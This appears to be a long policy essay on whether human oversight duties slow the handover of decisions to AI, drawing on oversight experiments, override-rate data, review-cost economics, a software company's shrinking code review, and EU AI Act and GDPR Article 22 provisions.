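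Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but apparently not for long. When a task with a hidden error came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed the error in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct task came in between, they fixed it in one of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Participants fixed 28 per cent of hidden errors in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had performed, though practice could explain some of the improvement. Skill in Python also helped, with beginners fixing 17 per cent of hidden errors and advanced programmers 57 per cent, but experience with AI agents did not. If that holds elsewhere, an organisation that lets its staff lose their original skill can't make up for it by having them use the AI more.

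Better displays have so far improved overseers' speed more than their accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, the agent and its user worked out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. The researchers then designed a display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it (*g* = −0.65), but their accuracy barely changed (*g* = 0.18), and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right (*g* = 0.85). With so few people, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

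Laboratory tasks differ from a job in which the same person supervises the same agent for months. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that most research on oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or is purely conceptual. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes one exception, the AI company Anthropic's measurements of how people use its agents. Experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. They may be moving from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. The measurements don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

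### What a low override rate means

Outside the laboratory, the figure people usually cite is the override rate, the share of recommendations that officials change, and it is often very low. Spain's police use a system called VioGén to score the risk that a woman who reports domestic violence will face more violence. An audit by the Eticas Foundation, which examines algorithms, found that officers kept the computed score in about 95 per cent of cases. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group.

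A low override rate can mean that the system is right or that nobody is checking its decisions. In the notation of the disability agency example, the override rate is *c* × *e*, the errors that officials correct, plus *w* × (1 − *e*), the correct decisions that they wrongly overturn. A rate of 5 per cent could come from a system that is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and officials who correct every error and overturn no correct decisions. It could also come from a system that is wrong in 20 per cent of cases and officials who correct only 9 per cent of those errors and overturn 4 per cent of its correct decisions.

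A higher override rate does not prove that oversight is good. The disability agency's reviewers would overturn about 2.3 per cent of the software's decisions, and nearly two thirds of those reversals would be mistakes. Green's warning against rewarding agencies for frequent overrides applies here.

Risk scores are also hard to check, because nobody can tell whether an individual prediction was right. A woman with a low score who comes to no harm may have been lucky, and one with a high score may have been kept safe by police protection. Auditors would need outcomes for large groups and would have to account for the protection each group received.

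In extreme cases, the time reviewers spend can be enough to show that they aren't checking the software's decisions. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had used software to help reject more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputed the report, but if the timing is right, the doctors cannot have read the files.

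No such measurement exists for the Polish clerks, but Panoptykon gave reasons to doubt that they agreed with the system only because it was good. The clerks had little time, feared repercussions from their supervisors, and believed the process was objective. The reason for VioGén's figure is less clear.

In Allegheny County, where software scores reports of child neglect, a technical fault caused the tool to show staff incorrect scores for a time. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. This is some of the best evidence that people can catch errors at work, because these were ordinary employees who did not know they were part of a test. They could also check the score against the family's records.

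American judges have gone furthest in ignoring scores. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk assessment when deciding on bail. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases there and found that judges changed their practice at first, then gradually returned to their old habits. This is reassuring for those who fear a gradual loss of control, since people kept the decision for years after the law introduced an algorithm. But the judges had decided on bail without the software before, and nobody could easily dismiss them for ignoring it, whereas the clerk in a Polish job centre was much easier to put under pressure.

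Software can therefore be accurate even when officials have little control over its decisions. An official who examines a case and agrees with the software can still decide cases without it, while one who approves the case unread may not be able to, but the log records both as approvals. If the software improves, overrides should fall even in an office where everyone is paying attention. An agency that relied only on the override rate would not know whether the software had improved or its officials had stopped checking.

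### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective at reducing risk if and only if four conditions hold. Each condition can fail separately and could be tested in its own way.

**Causal power** means that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work, or an office where by default nobody acts on what the overseer does. An auditor can test this by rejecting a sample of the welfare office's applications and checking whether the payments stop. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing drones, participants without a meaningful choice saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash. They also felt less knowledgeable, so lacking power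 may also make people feel that they understand a situation less well.

**Epistemic access** means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and identify which action would reduce it. The programmers who missed hidden errors were free to change the code, so most of them failed because they lacked this knowledge. The direct test is to plant errors and count how many the overseer finds.

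**Self-control** means that the overseer can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone with the authority and knowledge to act may still be too tired or bored to do so. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles when so little happens that any normal person's mind would wander. An employer could test for this by comparing how many planted errors people find in the first and last hours of a shift.

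**Fitting intentions** means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. This is the hardest condition to test, because overseers who don't care can behave well during an inspection. Working conditions give some indication. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts in computer science and psychology had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops were small and measured participants' experience, not their accuracy. But a person who finds a task pointless is unlikely to do it well for years. An auditor can at least ask whether officials suffer for overriding the software.

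Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. If they are right, an official is not fully to blame for what the software does when managers allow one minute per case and provide no means of understanding it. The conditions would then help a court recognize when an official is what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

They also define effectiveness by how well oversight reduces risk, and say that other objectives, such as human autonomy, might call for a different definition. This matters for gradual loss of control because all 12 of the disability agency's reviewers could meet the four conditions and the agency would still need hardly anyone else.

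### How an auditor could test compliance

Article 14 requires that a person be able to override a system, but Bauer points out that a regulator can't observe this ability directly. It can observe that an organisation appointed and trained someone, which is weak evidence. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, proposes that providers promise compensation if human oversight fails, so that only those with real oversight could afford the promise. His formal model uses assumed figures, so it is too early to say how such promises would work in practice.

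*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes evidence that organisations could collect now. If a bank says that a person approves an agent's actions but the approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the bank's policy allows. The test would record how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, whether the screen shows reviewers the consequences, and the quality of a sample of reviews. The bank would also insert harmless but materially wrong proposals and stop any that reviewers approved from taking effect. AESIA's "forced error" mode does much the same in a test environment, where officials may be more alert than in their normal work.

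A test of this kind can be small. If the welfare office slipped 100 files with known errors into its 200,000 applications and officials caught 40, their true detection rate would probably be between about 30 and 50 per cent, which is precise enough to show that oversight is weak. At one minute per file, checking the planted cases would take officials 100 minutes a year. Preparing convincing errors would take longer, and the office would also need to measure how often officials overturn correct decisions. The test would still need far fewer resources than a full experiment, which Langer and colleagues think many firms could not afford.

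Langer and colleagues raise problems that planting errors to test overseers does not solve. Someone has to decide when to repeat the test, for example after a software update or a change of staff. In some areas people disagree about what counts as an error, because definitions of fairness conflict and no decision can satisfy them all. Langer and colleagues suggest that auditors start with a checklist and run an experiment if the result is unclear. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could be judged compliant after the fact.

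Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum detection rate. An office that found its officials had a detection rate of 40 per cent would know it had a problem, but could not tell from the text of the law whether it had broken the rules.

### Approval at checkpoints

It is impractical for a person to check everything an agent does when it acts hundreds of times a day. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common arrangements. The agent can stop for approval before each action that might matter, act and let a person inspect the results, or work alone until a warning sign appears, such as sensitive data, an irreversible step or low confidence.

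Singapore's government took up this approach in its voluntary 2026 framework for AI agents, which asks organisations to require human approval at critical checkpoints. The separate *Singapore Consensus*, on research priorities, notes that Microsoft has argued for asking people to approve only high-impact or uncertain actions, and that Perplexity and Anthropic describe approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. All three companies sell AI agents and would benefit from rules that demand fewer approvals, but the experiments give their position some support, since people find more errors when they have a reason to look.

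Evidence for checkpoints is still slight. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites earlier work in which users preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only the end result, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. One practitioner interviewed for the paper often approves requests without much thought when in a hurry, and a checkpoint does not remove the time pressure. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes untested hypotheses, including that people review requests more closely when they can preview an action's effects and less closely as requests accumulate during a session. It also recommends letting people undo an agent's actions, so they need not catch every problem in advance.

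Checkpoints may improve oversight while speeding up delegation. Suppose the welfare office's agent takes ten actions on each of 200,000 applications a year. If officials had to approve every action, there would be two million approvals, and hardly anyone would read them. If officials approve only refusals, and one application in ten is refused, one full-time official with some part-time help could properly review all 20,000 at six minutes each. More of the families the agent wrongly refused would get their money, but no one would look at the other 180,000 applications, so whoever chooses the checkpoints decides how much of the work passes to AI.

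### A study that could measure the effect on delegation

Almost all the evidence above concerns whether a person improves an individual decision. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, found that most studies measured short-term performance on a task. Researchers often discussed accountability and patient safety but rarely tested them. Even well-designed experiments of this kind cannot show whether oversight duties slow delegation to AI, because that depends on what organisations do afterwards.

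A government could test whether human overseers change what happens by introducing the same software in 60 benefits offices and randomly assigning the offices to three groups. Officials in 20 offices would check only a sample of cases. In another 20, they would have to approve every case, with no minimum time per case. In the last 20, they would have to record their own decision on every case before seeing the software's. Researchers would then follow the offices for five years and measure the human hours spent per case, the share of planted errors that officials catch, the number of staff who can decide a case unaided, and how many more tasks each office hands to AI.

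The competing views predict different results. If oversight duties slow the loss of human control, offices in the third group should keep more skilled staff and automate fewer other tasks. If Green is right, the second group should soon resemble the first, apart from the signatures. If success at catching errors reassures managers, offices whose officials find the most planted errors should automate their next task sooner than the others.

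With 20 offices in each group, researchers could reliably detect only a large difference, of about 0.9 standard deviations. A public agency also doesn't compete with rivals that automate faster, so the result would be weak evidence about companies.

From December 2027, the AI Act's duties should apply to hiring software but not, for example, to software that chooses suppliers. Researchers could compare how far the same firms automate both functions before and after that date, and do the same for similar firms outside the EU. If the duties push automation from hiring into purchasing, a comparison within firms would overstate how much they slow automation, so researchers would also need to measure the total across both functions. They would have to start collecting data well before the deadline. In programming, the change is already fast. According to Anthropic, the share of projects on the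 code-sharing site GitHub that show activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

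## Whether oversight duties survive competition

A lender or an insurer that reviews cases carefully can lose customers to a cheaper rival, a risk that a benefits office does not face. In the private sector, oversight duties can slow the handover of decisions to AI only if companies keep obeying them while competitors look for savings, and if legislators keep them in force.

### When a review pays for itself

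Suppose a lender uses software to decide loan applications, and each wrong decision costs it €500 on average in bad debts or lost business. Having a person review the decisions saves the lender money when

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of the review.

If the software is wrong in 4 per cent of cases, the reviewer catches half of the errors, and each error caught saves €500, a review is worth 0.04 × 0.5 × €500, or €10. A review takes ten minutes, which costs €5 at €30 an hour, so the lender would employ the reviewer even if no law required it. If the software's error rate falls to 0.5 per cent, the same review is worth €1.25 and still costs €5. Once the error rate is below 2 per cent, the lender loses money on reviews and keeps the reviewer only because of the law.

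The lender can also obey the letter of the law for much less. A 15-second review costs 12.5 cents. Even if the reviewer catches nothing, the lender is about €3.63 better off per application than with a ten-minute review, or €725,000 a year on 200,000 applications. It can then offer cheaper loans, and rivals that still review properly have to accept lower profits or shorten their reviews too.

The model leaves out correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn, which reduce the value of review further. It also includes only the lender's losses. A lender that wrongly refuses an applicant loses some interest, but the applicant may lose the chance to buy a home. If courts made the lender pay for such harm, it would have more reason to review, but at an error rate of 0.5 per cent, each error would have to cost it €2,000 before a ten-minute review paid for itself. The lender also earns nothing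 from keeping people who can decide applications unaided, although society might one day need them.

### What a regulator can see

A fine deters the lender only if the chance of detection multiplied by the fine exceeds the €725,000 it gains each year. The fine has to be more than €7.25 million if the chance of detection is one in ten, and more than €72.5 million if it is one in a hundred. If inspectors check only that the lender has appointed and trained a reviewer, the chance of detection is zero because the lender has done both, so no fine is large enough to deter it.

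Inspectors could get better evidence by planting errors, reading the logs to see how long each approval took, or comparing the lender's payroll with its caseload. Reviewing 200,000 applications for ten minutes each takes 21 full-time employees, while 15-second reviews take about half of one employee's time. A payroll with only one reviewer would therefore prove that the reviews are short, though having 21 would not prove that any of them is paying attention.

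Another way is to question the people responsible, as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes for companies that use AI to build more advanced AI. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work, such as a change to how a model is trained, and ask the people in charge to explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. Together they would need to understand its design thoroughly and its results well, but nobody would have to explain why the model behaves as it does. If they failed, the company would have to stop developing that work, and any release that depended on it, until they understood it. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release anything.

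The audits test understanding directly, and they are inexpensive because the auditor needs only a sample. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. But nobody has tried the audits on AI developers, and a company that halts its work after failing one falls behind rivals that never agreed to be audited. The audits therefore need the backing of a regulator or an agreement among competitors.

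### Promises that courts will enforce

Customers might pay for real oversight where regulators cannot see it. An accountancy firm that prepares reports with AI might tell clients that its staff could catch and repair the AI's mistakes, but a rival without such staff can make the same claim. Bauer proposes that firms promise compensation if the work fails, and he uses a formal model, dated September 2026, to study how large a promise courts would enforce. The model covers penalty clauses in contracts, not regulators' fines.

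Let *v* be the value of the work and *θ* the probability that a client can establish a failure when one occurs. The promise fully compensates the client on average only if it is at least *v*/*θ*. It also has to be no more than the firm could pay from its capital and insurance, and no more than *m* × *v*, where *m* is the multiple of the client's loss that courts will enforce. So however rich the firm is, the promise works only if *m* is at least 1/*θ*. If clients can establish 85 per cent of failures, *m* has to be at least 1.18. If they check the work with AI built on the same underlying model, they will tend to miss the same mistakes. If that halves *θ*, *m* has to be at least 2.35.

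Bauer makes three assumptions about the courts. First, contracts specify the highest multiple of compensation that the law might allow, and a court either enforces it in full or reduces it to plain compensation (*m* = 1). Second, the court enforces it in full only if it sees a legitimate interest to protect, a test the UK Supreme Court set in *Cavendish* in 2015. In this model the interest is the upkeep of human skill, and the court recognises it only where a promise to pay such a multiple could distinguish firms that have the skill from those that don't, given the multiple that the market expects courts to enforce. Third, cases differ in how easily clients can prove a failure.

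If *F*(*m*) is the share of cases in which a promise works at an expected multiple of *m*, and *λ* is the most that courts might add to compensation, then the multiple that the market comes to expect is

*m*′ = 1 + *λF*(*m*).

If everyone expects plain compensation (*m* = 1), no promise works, because clients can never establish every failure. So *F*(1) = 0, and the expected multiple stays at 1. Courts don't protect skill because no contract rewards it, and no contract rewards it because courts don't protect it. Bauer's figures for England (*λ* = 3) give a second stable outcome at a multiple of 4. Markets that expect more than 1.77 move up to 4, and the rest fall back to 1. Bauer places the United States and Austria at plain compensation, whatever people expect.

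A shock to insurance can push a market from the higher outcome to the lower one. Some insurers excluded generative AI from their cover in January 2026. In Bauer's example, such an exclusion means firms can pay at most 1.5 times the value of the work, so they can't credibly promise more and courts have less to protect. The market recovers if the exclusion lasts one period, but if it lasts three, the market falls to plain compensation and stays there even after the insurers return.

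These results matter for the review-cost model because the promise raises the cost of each error. At an error rate of 0.5 per cent, a firm that owes four times a €500 loss finds a ten-minute review worth the €5 it costs, as long as clients can prove every failure. Under plain compensation, the review is worth €1.25. If the error rate fell to 0.1 per cent, the review would be worth only €1 even with the fourfold payment.

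Bauer did not estimate his figures from data, and he knows of no court that has recognised maintaining human skill as an interest worth protecting. The parties might also avoid the problem by rewriting their contracts so that the payment no longer counts as a penalty, though he thinks the cost of doing so limits the damage. A more basic difficulty is that the promise is made to a paying client, and someone refused a loan by a bank's software has no such contract.

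### A company that doubled its output

Software developers provide some of the best evidence of what a firm does when AI produces more than its staff can check. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally checks before it takes effect, or "merges". *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

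The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers estimated how much of this increase was due to AI by comparing the change in developers' output after they adopted it with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by about half, though other methods gave smaller figures, one of them not statistically significant. By the end, AI had written about 90 per cent of the pull requests.

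The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share approved without comment stayed at about half. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

By these figures, the company's reviewers commented on roughly two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that received no human review rose about ninefold. Careful review remained slow. Among merged pull requests with a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The company's overall speed recovered because it sent a smaller share of its changes through careful review.

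He and colleagues treat two findings as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. After merging AI-written changes, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. They caution that growth in the number of pull requests dilutes the share of reverts, and that neither measure captures security incidents or code that becomes harder to maintain.

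The review-cost model predicts this for a company that is free to choose, and this one had no legal duty to review code and apparently lost little by reviewing less of it. If a law had required a human approval for every pull request, the company could have complied by adding more silent approvals. The company's target made the drop in review easier to overlook, because it counted merged changes and there was no target for review. But this was one company with unlimited AI budgets and unusual enthusiasm for the technology, so others may change more slowly.

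Volunteers who maintain open-source software have no shareholders to satisfy, yet they are under similar strain, so limited human attention may explain as much of the decline in human review as competition for profit does. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8 per cent of 239 respondents reported more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by people with AI closed without an explicit review, and that contributors with little stake in a project got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code, with fewer human review comments per line.

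### The delay of the AI Act

Companies can also ask legislators to relax a duty that costs too much. The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, including human oversight, before any company had to comply with them. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025, and the European Parliament's two lead committees backed the provisional agreement in June 2026 by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of the duties from 2 August 2026 to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

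In the preamble, the legislators explained that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. They argued that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs without good reason, and that the delay would not lower the level of protection. The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site and so a weak source, quotes a Cypriot minister who called streamlining essential for the EU's "digital sovereignty". It also reports that the campaign group Finance Watch warned that someone refused a loan by a biased model might never learn of it or have any remedy, and that 127 civil society groups and trade unions urged the Commission to drop its plans. Finance Watch's warning applies less to fully automated refusals, which Article 22 of the GDPR still covers.

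The official reason for the delay is plausible, since standards bodies were still drafting the norms in 2025. But the delay was also part of a wider programme to reduce administrative burdens and improve competitiveness, which by then included ten packages of amendments. Legislators judged the burden too heavy before they had evidence from companies that had complied with the oversight duty. That supports the view that competitive pressure weakens such duties, though less strongly than a repeal would have.

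The Commission had wanted the duties to start when the standards were ready, but the legislators set fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Another delay would require another law, although late standards would again be an argument for one.

An exemption for older systems may matter as much as the delay. The duties will not apply to a system already on the market when they start, unless its design later changes significantly. A system qualifies if the provider has lawfully sold or put into service one unit of that type and model by then. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 could therefore sell it to new customers in 2029 without meeting the oversight requirements. Those customers would be exempt too, because the Act's term "operators" includes deployers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in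 any case, but systems for private firms have no such deadline.

Companies thus have a reason to automate before the deadline, and those that do will have lower costs than firms that start later. But AI improves quickly, and a firm that leaves its software unchanged to keep the exemption will fall behind rivals with newer models. Competition could therefore lead firms to give up the exemption within a few years.

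The regulation also changed what some duties require. For products such as medical devices, the Commission may limit particular requirements, including Article 14 on human oversight, where other EU law protects people at least as well. Employers must now take measures to support AI literacy among staff who use AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level. Article 26 still requires overseers of high-risk systems to be competent.

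One amendment makes the quality of oversight easier to observe. The Commission's AI Office will supervise AI systems whose provider also develops the general-purpose model inside them, as well as AI in the largest online platforms. Its inspectors may enter premises, examine records, question staff and appoint outside auditors, so they could find out how long reviews take. Most lenders and employers that only use such systems will still answer to national authorities.

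### The proposal to loosen Article 22

The GDPR's restriction on automated decisions, Article 22, has been in force since 2018 and has so far fared better. But the Commission proposed loosening it in the same month as its AI Act proposal. At present, a company can rely on a contract to justify fully automating a serious decision only if automation is necessary for that contract. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects that the Commission's version would weaken this test. If necessity depends on how a company has designed its service, she argues, automation becomes lawful merely because the business model relies on it. She works for the campaign network EDRi, which opposes the package.

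Under her reading, competition would gradually change what the law allows. Once most lenders offered decisions within seconds, a lender could argue that automated decisions are necessary for its contracts because a human would take too long. The current test makes that argument harder to make.

The member states resisted at first. In February 2026 Cyprus, which then chaired the Council's meetings, circulated a draft that deleted the change, as the German news site netzpolitik.org reported in *Datenschutz-Reform*. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Accounts of that position focus on personal data, cookies and security incidents, and do not make clear whether it kept the deletion.

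The law has not changed yet. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with Parliament will begin once its members agree their own position. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, the privacy group noyb expects most of the centre-right to favour looser rules, while the centre-left and increasingly the far right oppose them.

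According to noyb, the Council's October position would still help AI companies by making it generally lawful to process personal data for AI without people's consent. Governments seem more willing to let companies use personal data than to give up a right that people can already use against a machine's decision. The contrast with the AI Act suggests that a duty is safer once it is in force, but two laws are too few to show this.

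### Human checks that have lasted

Some industries have kept expensive human checks for decades. Bodkin and colleagues mention laws that certify the knowledge of nuclear operators, medicine manufacturers and the people responsible for companies' financial statements. In the United States, anyone who operates a reactor's controls needs a personal licence and must pass regular tests to keep it. Under EU law, a "qualified person" must certify every batch of a medicine before the manufacturer can sell it. Airliners carry two pilots, although automation does much of the flying.

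The review-cost model explains part of this. If a mistake could cause a €10 billion accident and the operator would prevent half of such mistakes, checking a decision with a one-in-a-million chance of error is worth €5,000. Few errors in lending or hiring cost anywhere near €10 billion, and the person the software wrongly rejects usually bears most of the loss. A plane crash also damages the whole industry, so airlines have a common interest in strict rules.

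Inspectors can also easily see whether a cockpit has a second pilot, an operator holds a licence, or a batch of medicine has a signature. The same rule binds every competitor in a market, including importers. EU law requires the qualified person's certificate for imported medicines too, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the check by moving abroad. An online lender abroad may be harder to supervise.

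The cockpit rule also sets the number of pilots per flight, so an airline that doubles its flights needs about twice as many pilots. The AI Act, by contrast, lets a lender process twice as many applications with the same reviewer. The fixed ratio of people to work is the most useful feature of the older rules for slowing a gradual loss of control, because it keeps an industry dependent on people as it grows.

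Even such rules can be relaxed. Airliners once also carried a flight engineer, but airlines dropped the post when aircraft began to monitor their own systems. Pilots who rarely fly by hand may lose the skill, as Bainbridge predicted in "Ironies of Automation", so having two pilots in the cockpit does not guarantee that both are capable. Existing rules also don't automatically cover new technology. In 2026, American banking regulators revised their guidance on the models banks use for decisions, but excluded generative and agentic AI because they considered it too new and fast-changing.

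Bodkin and colleagues also note that the older regimes test people on machines whose principles engineers understand well, while nobody can yet read an AI system's behaviour from its code. An examiner can ask a reactor operator what will happen if a valve closes. A loan officer could explain the lender's policy and spot a missing payslip, but could not predict the software's behaviour in the same way. A licence for overseers would therefore have to test their ability to decide the cases themselves.

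## How much delegation the laws reach

A licence for overseers, like any other oversight duty, can slow the handover to AI of only those decisions that the law covers. The AI Act's oversight duties apply to particular products and a list of uses, and the GDPR's restriction applies to decisions that machines make about individuals.

### How the AI Act decides what is high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that comes under certain EU safety laws and needs an outside body's assessment before sale. Medical devices, toys and lifts are examples. The July 2026 amendments narrowed this category. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a safety component must now be meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or be something whose failure would endanger people. Software that stops a robot arm when a worker comes near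 would qualify, but software that only makes the arm work faster would qualify only if its failure could hurt someone. The amendments also moved machinery to a part of the Act with fewer duties.

A system can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the Act lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive, so a system that does something else in one of these areas is not high-risk. The list covers software that rates a person's creditworthiness or prices health or life insurance for individuals, but not software that rates only companies or prices car or home insurance. The Commission says the list is short to spare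 most systems in these areas unnecessary burdens.

The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, after missing a legal deadline of 2 February. It is not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), from November, still calls the document a draft.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its "intended purpose", meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This gives the provider a large say in how its own product is classified. Under the draft, however, a provider whose advertisements show the product ranking job applicants cannot avoid high-risk status by excluding hiring in its terms of service. A deployer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants can become subject to the provider's duties.

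The seller of a general-purpose AI agent can accept the high-risk duties or consistently exclude the listed uses. If it excludes them, its customers can still use the agent for everything else without appointing an overseer. Even if the seller accepts the duties, those duties may not cover the agent's other work. In its discussion of credit scores, the European Commission writes that the compliance assessment should cover only the high-risk purpose.

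### Tasks that the Act exempts

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system whose use is on the list. The system must do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve a person's finished work, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepare for an assessment. It must not materially influence the decision or profile people, meaning use personal data to evaluate them. The provider judges for itself whether the system meets these conditions, then documents its reasoning and registers the system in an EU database. Authorities can check the classification and fine a provider that has evaded the rules.

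In the Commission's examples from benefits offices, software that translates applications qualifies for the exemption. Software that summarises an interview also qualifies if the official was present and can check the summary. Software that summarises medical reports qualifies if the official still reviews the relevant information in them. Software that recommends an outcome does not qualify.

These exemptions make sense if the aim is to prevent wrong decisions, because an official still makes each one. They have more effect on how many officials are needed. Suppose that before the disability agency bought its AI system, a caseworker spent 152 minutes on each claim reading records, writing up interviews and looking up rules, and 40 minutes deciding it. If exempt software halved the 152 minutes, each claim would take 116 minutes instead of 192, and the agency would need about 242 caseworkers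 instead of 400 before any of its software counted as high-risk.

Two conditions in the draft make this harder. The official is supposed to go back to the medical reports, and doing so carefully reduces the time saved. An official who relies on the summary lets it influence the decision, contrary to the reason for the exemption. The Commission also treats systems that work together as a single system if their joint output materially influences an individual decision, and it extends this to AI agents. A supplier therefore can't split a decision-making agent into exempt pieces. But an agency can buy separate tools that only translate, transcribe and summarise, and together these may replace more human work than one system that recommends decisions.

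### When a decision counts as automated

The GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions is not limited to a list of uses. Its reach depends on what counts as the decision and how much a person must contribute before that decision no longer counts as solely automated. Courts addressed both questions in 2023.

The first case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA withheld the details, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

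In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The Court of Justice was also concerned that applicants would lack protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would then owe them no explanation under Article 22, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score worked.

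The other rulings came from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in April 2023, in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for fraud. A lower court had accepted Uber's argument that employees reviewed each case, but the appeal court found that the employees' part was little more than symbolic. Uber had not given the drivers a personal hearing or shown that the reviewers were qualified to judge the cases. In related rulings, the court also treated Uber's ride allocation and fare setting, and the deductions Ola's software made from drivers' pay, as automated decisions.

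These rulings make Article 22's reach depend more on who really decides. Under the SCHUFA test, the profiles that Polish job centres once used would probably count as automated decisions, since clerks changed fewer than one in a hundred. The Uber ruling partly addresses Green's complaint that an agency can escape the rule by having someone sign off.

But a company can keep its system after a court rules that the decisions are automated, either by appointing reviewers who do more or by relying on an exception, such as necessity for a contract. Nobody expects a person to assign every taxi ride, so for that kind of decision a driver can at most get an explanation and a human review on request. Someone also has to bring the case. All three companies were making decisions about identifiable people who had a reason to sue, but a firm that lets AI choose its investments does not create such a claimant.

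### Which functions have an oversight duty

The EU's duties are spread unevenly across eight functions through which people steer the economy, the culture and the state. The high-risk duties in the table will apply from December 2027.

| Function | Must a person oversee the AI? | Provision | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Yes | AI Act, Annex III point 4(a), with Articles 14 and 26; GDPR Article 22 if no person takes a real part | Writing a job description from a recruiter's own requirements |
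| Credit | Yes, for loans to individuals | AI Act, Annex III point 5(b); GDPR Article 22, as in SCHUFA | Loans to companies; fraud detection; special loans such as those for travel |
| Corporate strategy | No | None | All of it, unless the system also evaluates staff |
| Investment | Only for automated trading | Not the AI Act; EU financial-market rules require firms to monitor trading algorithms and be able to stop them | Choosing which companies and projects to fund |
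| Drafting of laws | No | None; Annex III point 8 covers courts, dispute resolution, elections and referendums | All of the drafting |
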